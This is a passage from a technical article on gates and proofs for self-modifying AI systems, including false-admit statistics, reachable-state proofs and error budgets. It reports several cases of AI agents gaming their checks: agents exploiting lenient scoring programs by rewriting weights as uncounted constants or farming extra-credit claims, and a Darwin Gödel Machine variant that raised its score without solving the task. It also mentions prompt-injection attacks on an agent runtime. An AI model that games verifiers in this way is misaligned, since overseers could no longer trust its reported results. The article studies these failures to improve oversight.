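# Zero observed false admits and machine-checked guarantees for self-modifying systems

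## Gates for self-modification and two claims about their safety

A self-modifying system is a computer system whose own operation changes the rules that govern what it does later. The rules can be program code, the numerical weights of a neural network, or written instructions that a language model reads before each task. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, makes explicit that whether a change counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A model retrained by an outside engineer does not modify itself, but the same calculation is self-modification if the training loop is part of the system. Koch also distinguishes the rule a system follows, the mechanism that changes the rule, and the criterion that decides which changes to keep. An agent that rewrites its own file-editing tool alters a rule, while one that rewrites the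 tests its changes have to pass alters the criterion.

A gate is a procedure that admits or rejects candidates, which are proposed modifications not yet in force. The proposer, which produces the candidates, can be a language model, a search procedure or a person. Developers make two claims for such gates. One is that the gate admitted no unsafe candidates in testing. The other is that a computer-checked proof rules out unsafe states for the whole system, however many modifications it goes through. These claims concern different objects and rest on different evidence, though they can sound like a weaker and a stronger version of the same assurance.

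### One candidate from proposal to installation

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. An automated training loop proposes a lower learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts a network's weights). It trains a branch from the current checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and the branch scores higher on development data. That score alone does not justify installing the branch, because the same data helped to select it as a candidate. The system therefore freezes the candidate, the incumbent version, the scoring rule and the sampling rule. The gate then scores both versions on newly sampled examples and compares the evidence with a threshold fixed beforehand. If the evidence crosses the threshold and the version about to be installed is still the frozen candidate, the candidate becomes the new incumbent and later proposals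 start from it. Otherwise the old version stays. The system records the attempt in either case.

The evaluator, the confirmation data and the gate's own code are in a protected layer that no candidate may rewrite. Without that protection, the gate would be evaluating changes to itself, and the logical limits of self-reference would apply.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate for language-model agents. When an agent fails at something, it writes a behavioural rule meant to prevent the failure and stores the rule in an external workspace. A runtime outside the agent's reach then tests the rule by replaying up to three recorded sessions that contain the failure and up to two that contain behaviour worth protecting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05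 in one of the failure sessions, and no measured score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more. Across 16 runs, the gate rejected 383 rules on replay evidence. Of these, 211 repaired the failure that prompted them but damaged something that had worked before, so a gate that checked only the original failure would have kept them.

The count of rejections is good evidence that there are bad rules for a gate to catch. It doesn't show how many bad rules this gate admitted, because it covers only rejections and relies on the gate's own replays. Measuring false admits requires a judge other than the gate.

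### Labels and error rates

A safety label is a verdict on whether a candidate is really safe, made by a source other than the gate. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, assumes an oracle that supplies such verdicts by exhaustive simulation or formal proof. Consulting the oracle on every candidate would take too many resources, so the gate serves as a substitute that needs fewer.

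A false admit is an unsafe candidate that the gate lets through. The observed false-admit rate is the number of false admits divided by the number of unsafe candidates in the test. The true positive rate is the share of safe candidates that the gate admits. Suppose a test contains 1,000 candidates, 200 labeled unsafe and 800 labeled safe. If the gate admits 3 of the unsafe candidates and 600 of the safe ones, the observed false-admit rate is 1.5% and the true positive rate is 75%. Dividing the 3 false admits by all 1,000 candidates would give 0.3%, but adding safe candidates to the test would lower that figure even if the gate stayed the same.

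An observed rate also differs from $\delta$, which is Scrivens's notation for the probability that the gate admits an unsafe candidate drawn from a given source. Even when the observed count is zero, $\delta$ could be above zero, and working out how far above requires statistics.

The papers use different terms and count different errors. Scrivens counts unsafe modifications that the gate accepts. Wu and colleagues count "false commitments", which are adopted changes that fail to improve a declared score, including changes that make no difference. A harmless but useless change is therefore an error under Wu and colleagues' definition but may be a correct admission under Scrivens's.

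### Proof and benchmark

The idea of a gate that requires proof goes back to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software contains an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what the designer knows of the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for the reward the machine can expect over its remaining life. It generates pairs of replacement programs and proofs, and the machine switches to a replacement only after the searcher finds a proof that switching now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is.

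"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing the search, so the comparison accounts for better rewrites that the machine might find later. However, the machine must skip every improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time or memory. The theorem is about utility, so it covers safety only to the extent that the utility function expresses it.

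Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judged the proof requirement impossible to meet in practice and replaced it with experiments. Their system begins with one coding agent built around a fixed language model. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, has that agent modify its own code, and scores the result on a programming benchmark. To enter the archive, the new agent only has to compile and still be able to edit a codebase. Scores mainly affect which agents become parents; high-scoring agents are more likely to be picked, but every archived agent has some chance. After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues also observed a variant that raised its score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

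The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists successors that include a Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of whole lineages of agents. Wu and colleagues take an approach between the two traditions. Like Schmidhuber, they require a justification before each change, but they accept a statistical certificate with a limited probability of error instead of a proof.

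### The two claims in logical form

The claim from testing needs only the terms already given. Let $g$ be the gate and let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be the unsafe candidates in the test. "Among the $m$ unsafe candidates tested, none was admitted" then becomes

$$\text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } m:\quad g(u_i) = \text{reject}.$$

The claim from proof concerns states. A state is everything about the system that bears on what it can do next: its current code, its memory, the permissions it holds. A reachable state is any state that the system can get into from its starting state by allowed steps, and installing an admitted candidate is one kind of step. A specification is the formal statement of what counts as safe. Writing $\mathrm{Reach}$ for the set of reachable states and $\mathrm{Safe}$ for the specified property, the claim is

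$$\text{for every } s \text{ in } \mathrm{Reach}:\quad \mathrm{Safe}(s).$$

Both claims begin with "for every", and one counterexample refutes either. The testers have checked every item on the list $u_1, \dots, u_m$, but nobody can check every state in $\mathrm{Reach}$ for a system of realistic size. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain how a finite proof can still cover all of $\mathrm{Reach}$. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every allowed step preserves. By induction on the number of steps, the property holds in every reachable state, and if it also rules out violations, the system is safe. Each part of the argument concerns a single state or step, so the proof doesn't have to follow a complete run.

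In a machine-checked proof, a computer program verifies every step of such an argument. The proof kernel is the part of a proof assistant that does the checking, and users have to trust it. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of software repairs with proofs attached, uses Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Lean's kernel must accept the proof, and a separate check confirms that the proof contains no escape hatch such as "sorry", a keyword that lets the user leave a step unproved.

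In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) makes both kinds of claim about a small agent runtime in which no action may reach the outside world without a single-use token that a control component has issued for that action. In testing, the runtime blocked all 432 attacks that used injected instructions to try to trigger actions. Soni also built a simplified model of the token mechanism and had a program visit all 291 of its reachable states, none of which broke the rule. To show that the program could detect errors, he gave it a version of the model with a deliberate bypass, and it found a violation four steps from the start. The attacks are attempted actions rather than candidates, but the same reasoning applies. Checking every reachable state amounts to a proof about the model, but blocking 432 attacks does not prove that the runtime would block others, because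 nobody has a complete list of possible attacks.

### What separates the claims

On coverage, Kang and Kim point out that each passed test settles one instance, and that a finite list of instances settles the general statement only if the list is known to be complete. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) provides a practical example, although it concerns a checker for changes to programs in the teaching language Scratch, not a self-modifying system. An independent audit found eight false admits in parts of the checker that had passed their own test suites. After repairs, a campaign of 4,278 test variants produced none. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier passes, but it is still a finite list of passed tests.

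The claims also differ in how much of the system's history they cover. A test record usually consists of separate decisions, each about one candidate and one version of the system. In use, each admitted candidate changes the system that the next one enters. Tayebati and colleagues retest the whole set of active rules because rules that are harmless individually can do damage in combination, which tests of single candidates won't show. The claim about reachable states covers every sequence of admissions by definition. A proof that the gate is sound, meaning that it admits only safe candidates, does not establish how those candidates behave together unless its definition of "safe" covers that.

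One advantage of a test is that it runs the actual program, including any bugs, while a theorem is about a mathematical model of the program. In the Scratch work, a Lean proof establishes that the abstract model of the checker is sound, and the tests examine the executable checker and its connection to the real virtual machine. Soni replayed one million synthetic execution traces through his model, which rejected none. This is evidence that the model matches the code, though it too comes from a sample.

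Finally, "unsafe" means whatever the labels mark as unsafe in a test, and whatever violates the specification in a proof. A reviewer or a simulation can mislabel a candidate. A specification gives the same answer every time, but that answer may be wrong. Kang and Kim note that a safety statement can be true as written without expressing what people mean by safety. More testing against the same faulty labels will not expose the fault, nor will a more careful proof from the same faulty specification.

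### The gate that rejects everything

A gate that rejects every modification can satisfy both claims, but the system behind it never improves. Its observed false-admit rate is zero on any test. The claim about reachable states is also as easy to prove as it can be. Because nothing is ever installed, the reachable states are just those of the original system, and they are all safe if that system was safe when left alone.

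Scrivens and Wu and colleagues both raise the case of a gate that rejects every change. The remedy is to report the true positive rate as well, which is zero for such a gate. A test made up entirely of attacks cannot measure that rate because it contains no safe candidates. Lax gates admit changes they should reject. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues at one error tolerance, a policy that adopted whatever passed a quick screening on eight pairs of scores made at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs.

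For a system meant to improve indefinitely, Scrivens formalizes the remedy by requiring that the true positive rates of successive decisions sum to infinity, so that the expected number of admitted improvements is unbounded. This condition is deliberately weak. It allows very long gaps between improvements, but a gate that rejects everything fails it.

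## What zero observed false admits can show

A gate that has admitted none of $m$ unsafe candidates can still have a nonzero probability $\delta$ of admitting the next unsafe candidate from the same source. The clean record makes large values of $\delta$ implausible, and a larger $m$ makes smaller values implausible too.

### The rule of three

If the trials are independent and the gate admits each unsafe candidate with probability $\delta$, it rejects all $m$ of them with probability $(1-\delta)^m$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $\delta$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

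$$(1-\delta)^m = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

For small $\delta$, $\ln(1-\delta)$ is close to $-\delta$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. The bound is therefore roughly $3/m$, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Unsafe candidates tested, none admitted | Exact 95% bound on $\delta$ | $3/m$ | Chance of a false admit in 1,000 further unsafe candidates, if $\delta$ equals the bound |
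|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | over 99.99% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% | 26% |
| 298,000 | 0.0010% | 0.0010% | 1% |

The 95% means that a developer who computes such bounds for many gates will set the bound too low in at most 5% of cases. To say that this particular gate's $\delta$ is below the bound with 95% probability, the developer would also need to judge how likely different values of $\delta$ were before the test.

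Take a record of 300 unsafe candidates and no false admits. The bound is about 0.99%. At that rate the gate would admit about ten of the next 1,000 unsafe candidates, and the chance that it would admit at least one is 99.995%. The record does not show that $\delta$ is that high, but it cannot exclude it. To limit the chance of any false admit among those 1,000 to 1%, the developer needs $(1-\delta)^{1000} = 0.99$, or a $\delta$ of about 0.00001. A clean record supports that bound only when

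$$m = \frac{1000 \ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298{,}000,$$

nearly a thousand times as many trials as the developer has run.

Only unsafe candidates count toward $m$. If a test of 1,000 candidates contains 40 unsafe ones and the gate rejects all 40, the bound is 7.2%, not 0.3%.

Published zeros often rest on small values of $m$. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides whether to accept a coding agent's claim to have finished a task. Its unattended loop passed 10 of 10 scenarios without a false "done", and a component that checks signed evidence rejected all 18 classes of tampering tested. If the scenarios and the tampering classes were random samples, the 95% bounds would be 26% and 15%. In a larger experiment with planted faults, 2 of 1,800 runs under the same method still carried forward work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones,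 compared with 31 of 1,800 under a simpler loop. This failure is somewhat different from a false "done", but a gate that erred at the rate of 2 in 1,800 would pass ten scenarios without an error 99% of the time. The project page lists the two zeros first among its selected results and the 2 of 1,800 below them. The larger experiment is better evidence, because two failures in 1,800 independent trials give a 95% bound of about 0.35%, much lower than the bound from no failures in 300.

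All these bounds assume that the tested candidates were unsafe, were labeled correctly, and reached the gate. They also assume that the trials are independent, that later candidates resemble the tested ones, and that nobody adjusted the gate to pass this test. None of these assumptions appears in the formula, so it gives the same number even when one of them is false.

### Whether there was anything to admit

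AllPath is a language-model agent that trades in a practice account at live market prices and revises its trading strategies each night. Zhang (2026) reports in *AllPath* that 56 of these revisions took effect without human approval over five weeks, and that the integrity gates rejected none. These gates check that the strategy file has not changed since the agent drafted its revision, that the version number goes up, and that the revision does not change the fields that control who may trade and whether the strategy is live. The system had already checked the version number and the protected fields when the agent submitted each proposal. It then applied each revision within about two minutes, which left little time for the file to change.

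The design therefore nearly guarantees zero rejections, which is a different count from zero false admits. If none of the 56 revisions was unsafe by the standard these gates enforce, then $m$ is 0, and every value of $\delta$ from 0 to 1 fits the record equally well.

Some evidence suggests that a broader definition of "unsafe" would have given a different result. Earlier, when a person had to approve each revision, the operator vetoed two of six proposals that had passed every check, both times because of a disagreement about the market. During the autonomous period, the agent added 19 trading rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Zhang does not treat a removal as proof that the rule was bad, since an operator may restructure a strategy for other reasons. But the integrity gates could not have caught a bad rule, because all the rules were well formed.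 A separate circuit breaker, meant to restore human approval after heavy losses, never tripped.

A positive control guards against an empty test. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a script that compares the predicted and observed numbers of attempts an agent makes. If the script silently ran nothing, both numbers would be zero and the agreement would look perfect. The script therefore prints no results until one known case has finished successfully and another has stalled and halted. A developer testing a gate can do the same with a candidate that the gate must admit and one that it must reject. Switching the gate off is also a useful check, because the test should then count every unsafe candidate as a false admit. Soni's deliberate bypass, which the model-checking program had to find, served the same purpose.

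### Labels and the one bad input

Suppose a candidate replaces a function that takes one 32-bit number. The new function behaves correctly on all but one of the $2^{32}$ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and on the remaining input it switches off the system's access controls. If the gate runs the function on 10,000 random inputs, its chance of hitting the bad one is $10{,}000/2^{32}$, about 1 in 430,000, so it almost certainly admits the candidate.

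Now suppose the safety label comes from a separate labeler that also tests 10,000 random inputs, drawn independently. The labeler almost certainly misses the bad input as well and marks the candidate safe. The test then counts the mistake as a correct admission, which raises the gate's true positive rate. A test of 1,000 such candidates would have about a 99.8% chance of showing no false admits.

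A labeler drawing inputs at random would need about 12.9 billion draws for a 95% chance of finding the bad one, so trying every input once takes fewer tests. Whether the fault matters in use depends on who chooses the inputs. At 1,000 random inputs a second, the bad one turns up about once every 50 days, but an attacker who knows it can supply it immediately.

Real candidates can fail this narrowly. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a self-improving research agent that works on problems whose answers a program can check. In one run, the agent looked for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap operations, that would sort any 31 values in fewer than the record 180 operations. It found a network of 179 operations that failed on a single pattern of zeros and ones. A network that sorts all $2^{31}$ such patterns sorts any 31 values. The verifier tried all of them in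 about 15 seconds, so the faulty network could not pass. A verifier that tried 10,000 random patterns would have had about 1 chance in 215,000 of catching the failure.

Even this exhaustive check settled only the property it examined. The agent that wrote the task had entered the scoring range backwards, so a valid network of 179 operations would have scored 0.364, below the 0.455 given to the existing record. Validation on known cases did not reveal the error. Neither did an audit in which the verifier rejected all 23 invalid solutions devised by another agent, nor a final check by an agent that never saw the verifier. The error did no damage only because no agent found a better network.

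Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for programs that language models write to judge whether an agent has completed its task. They first audited the original benchmarks' checks and discarded 45 of 267 tasks. In 35 of these, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. If a gate and a labeler both relied on that code, they would make the same mistakes, and their agreement would look like accuracy.

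### Related trials and unfamiliar candidates

Ten near-copies of one unsafe candidate are closer to one trial than to ten. On tasks that the same benchmark judges by an agent's actions and their effects, the verifiers written by the model GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the 234 attacks. If the attacks were independent trials, this would give a bound of 1.3%. But they were spread over only 80 tasks, and all the attacks on a task faced the same verifier. If the attacks on each task succeed or fail together, there are only 80 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3.7%. (These verifiers also accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions, so they accepted no attacks in good part because they rejected most submissions.) The 1,800 runs of Huang and colleagues have the same problem, since their experiment used only 24 tasks.

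The tested candidates should also resemble those the gate will receive in use. Yin and colleagues examined 16 generated verifiers that had rejected valid solutions. Eight of the agents that wrote them had tested their work only on solutions that the faulty check already allowed. One verifier for a repair to Django, a web framework, wrongly rejected edits to certain files, but the agent's test repair edited a different file. The agent refined the verifier until its tests came out as intended, and more tests of the same kind would never have exposed the fault. The other eight agents submitted verifiers that they had never seen accept a complete valid solution.

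These 16 cases are wrong rejections, not false admits, and Yin and colleagues chose them to explain known failures, so they give no estimate of how common the problem is. The same mechanism would apply to false admits, because a developer who has not thought of some kind of unsafe candidate is likely to leave it out of both the gate and the test.

Suppose that 290 of the 300 unsafe candidates in a test try to widen permissions and 10 try to disable logging. The pooled bound is 0.99%, but the bound for the 10 logging candidates alone is 26%. If half of the unsafe candidates in later use try to disable logging, that kind alone could bring the overall false-admit rate to about 13%, even though the test recorded no false admits.

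A proposer that gains from admission can cause such a shift by itself. Agents in the Infinity Machine exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round of proposals. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. After further reductions had stopped improving the score, an agent "reached one parameter" in two and a half minutes by rewriting four of the network's weights as constants, which the scoring program did not count. The correct count was five. Ganesan names the human-written verifiers as the main remaining risk and reports that two of them were exploitable for a full round before they were fixed.

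Another task asked for signs of unknown planets in measurements of starlight. The last version of its scoring program accepted none of 80 random fake claims, which would support an upper bound of 3.7% on the rate at which it accepts such claims. That bound would not apply to claims from an agent that studies the scoring rules, because those claims are not random. Against an earlier version, one agent worked out which categories of claim carried extra credit and submitted 279 claims in them. Ganesan also reports seeing no attempt to escape the sandbox or read hidden data, but did not search for attempts systematically and calls this "an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate."

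### Tuning the gate on its own test

Suppose a developer tests a gate on 300 unsafe candidates, finds four false admits, adds a rule for each and runs the same 300 again. The count would now be zero even if each rule did nothing except recognize one of the four candidates. The second run shows that the developer made the repairs, but it gives no bound on $\delta$, because the repaired gate was built using the same candidates that test it. To get a bound, the developer has to freeze the repaired gate and draw new candidates.

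Choosing among gates has a similar effect. A gate with a true false-admit rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of rejecting 300 unsafe candidates in a row. If a team builds 20 such gates and tests each on its own fresh sample, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have no false admits. If the team reports only that gate, it will state a bound of 0.99%, slightly below the real rate, and readers will not know about the other 19. Testing one gate repeatedly until it has a run with no false admits is the same mistake, which sequential tests with an error budget are designed to control.

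The cycle of repair can last several rounds. In the planet-hunting task, the operator rewrote the task's scoring program four times, twice because agents had found loopholes. Each rewrite was sensible, but a result of zero false admits for the final version has to come from material that wasn't used in the rewriting.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same problem decades ago, with target failure probabilities of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ for missions of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), start from the formula used above. If a program fails on each input with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ inputs is $1-(1-p)^n$. A failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission corresponds to a mean time to failure of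 about $10^{10}$ hours, or more than a million years for a single copy of the system. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years, on average, to show one failure, and a test with conventional error rates would take them 342 years.

Butler and Finelli then consider one way around the problem, which is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. The extrapolation also assumes that a pattern seen at high failure rates holds at very low ones, which no feasible test can confirm.

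Another approach is to combine several programs. Two gates with false-admit rates of 1% would together let through only 0.01% of unsafe candidates if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such an experiment can reveal dependence at moderate failure rates, but at very low rates joint failures are too rare to observe, so it cannot show that failures are independent. The same difficulty affects a gate and a labeler built on the same language model.

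Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception that fits gates fairly well. The required test time depends on how often the system acts in service and how quickly a tester can run each case. The test takes 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that handles a single input a month, if each test lasts a tenth of a second. A gate may decide on only a few candidates a day. At one minute per trial, 298,000 trials would take one machine about 207 days and ten machines about three weeks. The obstacle is then finding enough candidates, because the developer needs 298,000 independent unsafe ones that resemble future candidates, each with a trustworthy label. Butler and Finelli observe that judging whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

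Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a period without failure. Roughly, a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another $t$ hours, unless the observer had strong reasons beforehand to expect better. For a gate, the corresponding calculation starts from the assumption that every value of $\delta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $m$ clean trials, the probability of $m$ more is

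$$\frac{m+1}{2m+1},$$

which is just over one half. After 300 clean trials, the probability of 1,000 more is 301/1301, or 23%. This is less gloomy than the calculation at the upper bound, because it averages over all values of $\delta$, including the small ones. It still leaves a 77% chance of at least one false admit.

Specialists disagree about how much the 1993 argument rules out. Ladkin (2025), in the mailing-list thread *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, reads it as showing that statistics cannot establish in advance the reliability required by the top three of the four safety levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems. He thinks they can confirm it only in hindsight, usually after years or decades of operation. Jones (2025), replying in the same thread, calls the work a position paper with some rough calculations and says it shows only that such testing takes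 a lot of effort and may cost too much. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at the top safety level, but another part concedes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

Jones is right that the demonstration is mathematically possible. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, so a developer can run enough of them if the target is modest and the test is fast. The targets that Ladkin has in mind require too many trials to be practical. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

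### A prior chance that the gate is perfect

One reply to these arguments starts from Butler and Finelli's own remark that software does not wear out, so in one sense a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. If so, an assessor can give some probability to the hypothesis that the gate is perfect, meaning that it never admits an unsafe candidate, rather than spread belief over every value of $\delta$. A clean record then raises that probability.

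Let $\pi$ be the probability of perfection before the test, and suppose that an imperfect gate admits unsafe candidates at a rate $p_0$. A perfect gate always produces a clean record, and an imperfect one does so with probability $(1-p_0)^m$. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{perfect} \mid m \text{ clean trials}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-p_0)^m}.$$

With $\pi = 0.5$, $p_0 = 0.001$ and $m = 300$, the factor $(1-p_0)^m$ is about 0.74, and the probability of perfection rises from 0.5 to about 0.57. An imperfect gate of this kind would pass the test about 74% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of perfection. To raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, the assessor needs 2,943 clean trials.

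The value of $p_0$ makes a large difference, as the following figures for 300 clean trials and a prior of 0.5 show.

| Rate $p_0$ if the gate is imperfect | Probability of perfection after the test | Chance of a false admit in 1,000 further unsafe candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 27% |
| 0.0001 | 0.51 | 4.7% |
| 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.5% |

A gate that fails often would probably have failed during the test. One that fails very rarely would probably pass, but it is also unlikely to fail in the next 1,000 trials. The most dangerous rate in the table is 0.001, which is low enough for a gate to pass 300 trials without failing and high enough for it to fail in the next 1,000. An assessor who doesn't know $p_0$ has no good reason to assume a less dangerous rate.

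Even in the reply's worst row, the chance of a false admit is 27%, compared with 77% under a uniform prior. But nearly all of this improvement comes from $\pi$, which the 300 trials cannot justify because the assessor must choose it before seeing them. With $p_0 = 0.001$, an assessor who started at 0.9 would end at 0.92 and so learn almost nothing from the test. A high prior has to be justified by knowledge of how the gate works, for example by a proof that covers every candidate.

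The formula also assumes that the labels are correct. If the labeler misses every unsafe candidate that the gate misses, as nearly always happens with the one bad input, an imperfect gate will show zero false admits, just as a perfect one would. The factor $(1-p_0)^m$ then becomes 1, and the probability of perfection stays at 0.5 however many trials the developer runs.

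## Error limits for a long series of modifications

A clean test record puts a likely upper limit on a gate's error rate per decision. But a system that modifies itself for years makes thousands of decisions, so even a small error rate can make a bad admission nearly certain. Some developers therefore aim to limit the probability that the gate *ever* admits a bad change to, say, 5%. Unlike a test record, this limit covers every future decision, though it still allows a chance of failure that a proof would rule out. It also depends on how the gate collects its evidence. In most of the published systems, a "bad" change is one that brings no improvement, which is different from an unsafe one.

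### How small errors add up

Many self-improving agents keep any change that raises the score on a small test set. Suppose a candidate and the current version answer 40 questions and disagree on 10. If the change makes no real difference, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either version, and the candidate scores higher with probability 386/1024, or 38%. The chance of adopting at least one of ten such candidates is about 99%.

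*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this rule to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever reaches significance. A larger test set reduces the noise only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the number of comparisons grows for as long as the system runs. In the paper's experiments, a language model proposed edits to the prompts of small agents (Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that solved grade-school mathematics problems. The rule scored each edit on the same 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 problems served as an audit. In runs where no large improvement was available, the rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of the adopted edits showed no gain in the audit. The smallest agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy in these runs.

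### Dividing an error budget

An error budget is the maximum permitted probability of making one or more wrong admissions over a series of tests. The developer divides this budget, $\alpha$, among the tests, and the share $\alpha_k$ is the maximum permitted probability of a wrong admission on the $k$-th test. The probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate error probabilities, so it is at most $\alpha$ if the shares sum to $\alpha$ or less. This holds even if the errors depend on one another.

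The number of tests may have no limit, so the shares have to shrink fast enough for an infinite series of them to have a finite sum. One allocation that works is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)} = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

In the sum of the first $K$ shares, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\alpha\,(1 - 1/(K+1))$, which never reaches $\alpha$. For a budget of 5%, the allocation looks like this:

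| Test number | Share for this test | Spent so far | Chance of an error so far if every test used 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 9.75% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 4.995% | over 99.99% |

The last column assumes that all candidates are worthless and that errors are independent. Shares of $\alpha/k$ would not work, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit. If the developer knows in advance that there will be at most $K$ tests, equal shares of $\alpha/K$ are enough.

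### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues build this allocation into the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), whose basic cycle the learning-rate example illustrated. The proposer may use development data without limit, since screening alone admits nothing. When the system freezes a candidate for confirmation, it assigns that candidate the next share of the budget. The gate then admits the candidate only if it passes a test at level $\alpha_k$ on fresh data. Rejected candidates use up their shares too. A developer who returns used shares to the budget or restarts it loses the original guarantee.

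The theorem requires that, given everything that happened before test $k$, a candidate with no real advantage has at most an $\alpha_k$ chance of passing. The fiftieth candidate may therefore depend on all 49 earlier results, but not on the data used to test it.

Wu and colleagues tried the procedure on an image classifier. For each test, they drew 25,000 images at random, with replacement, from a pool of 49,968. An image could appear in several tests, but the system froze each candidate before drawing the sample, so the candidate could not have been fitted to that sample. The first candidate came from a branch trained at a lower learning rate. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 of the draws, and only the incumbent was right on 954, so the gate installed the candidate. The second candidate started from the new incumbent and had gained 0.43 points on development data. In the confirmation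 test, however, only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the incumbent on 405, so the gate rejected it. A separate audit of 12,804 images measured accuracy at 65.4% for the initial model and 77.4% for the installed one, with the rejected candidate within 0.04 points of the installed model.

This run shows that the full cycle works, but not that the budget helps, because a gate that used 5% for both tests would have made the same decisions. The certificate also covers only accuracy on that pool, so a system that received enough feedback from the pool could learn its peculiarities and pass fairly without improving at anything else.

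In the simulation where quick screening led to a worthless or harmful adoption in 76.5% of runs, SGM had none in 2,000 runs but needed about 8.9 times as many paired evaluations. A gate that tested every candidate at 5%, with no error budget across tests, also had none and needed slightly fewer evaluations than SGM. In a second simulation of 40 rounds, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs under the 5% gate contained an error, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under SGM. Nearly all the difference came from changes with no effect. At most one run in 2,000 under the 5% gate admitted a harmful change, and none did under SGM.

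As a tradeoff, SGM missed more improvements. When even the best candidates won only 55% of comparisons, it adopted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the 5% gate. By the tenth test, a candidate that won 55% of comparisons had a 4.6% chance of passing SGM's confirmation test. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test at the same error level could raise that chance above 14.6% with at most 512 observations.

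The first version of the paper also shows how a certificate can be wrong. It presented a gain of 5.51 points on the image collection CIFAR-100 as certified. The revised version explains that this figure came from a different baseline comparison and that matched pairs give a gain of 1.54 points. The first version also reported that the gate had certified an improvement on a simpler collection, CIFAR-10, but the revised version's lower bounds for that improvement are all below zero.

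### Testing by betting

An ordinary significance test fixes the sample size in advance. If a developer checks the result after every observation and stops as soon as it looks significant, the real error rate rises above the stated one. An e-process, which is a running measure of evidence, avoids this problem. When the candidate has no real advantage, the e-process behaves like the wealth of a gambler playing a fair or unfavorable game.

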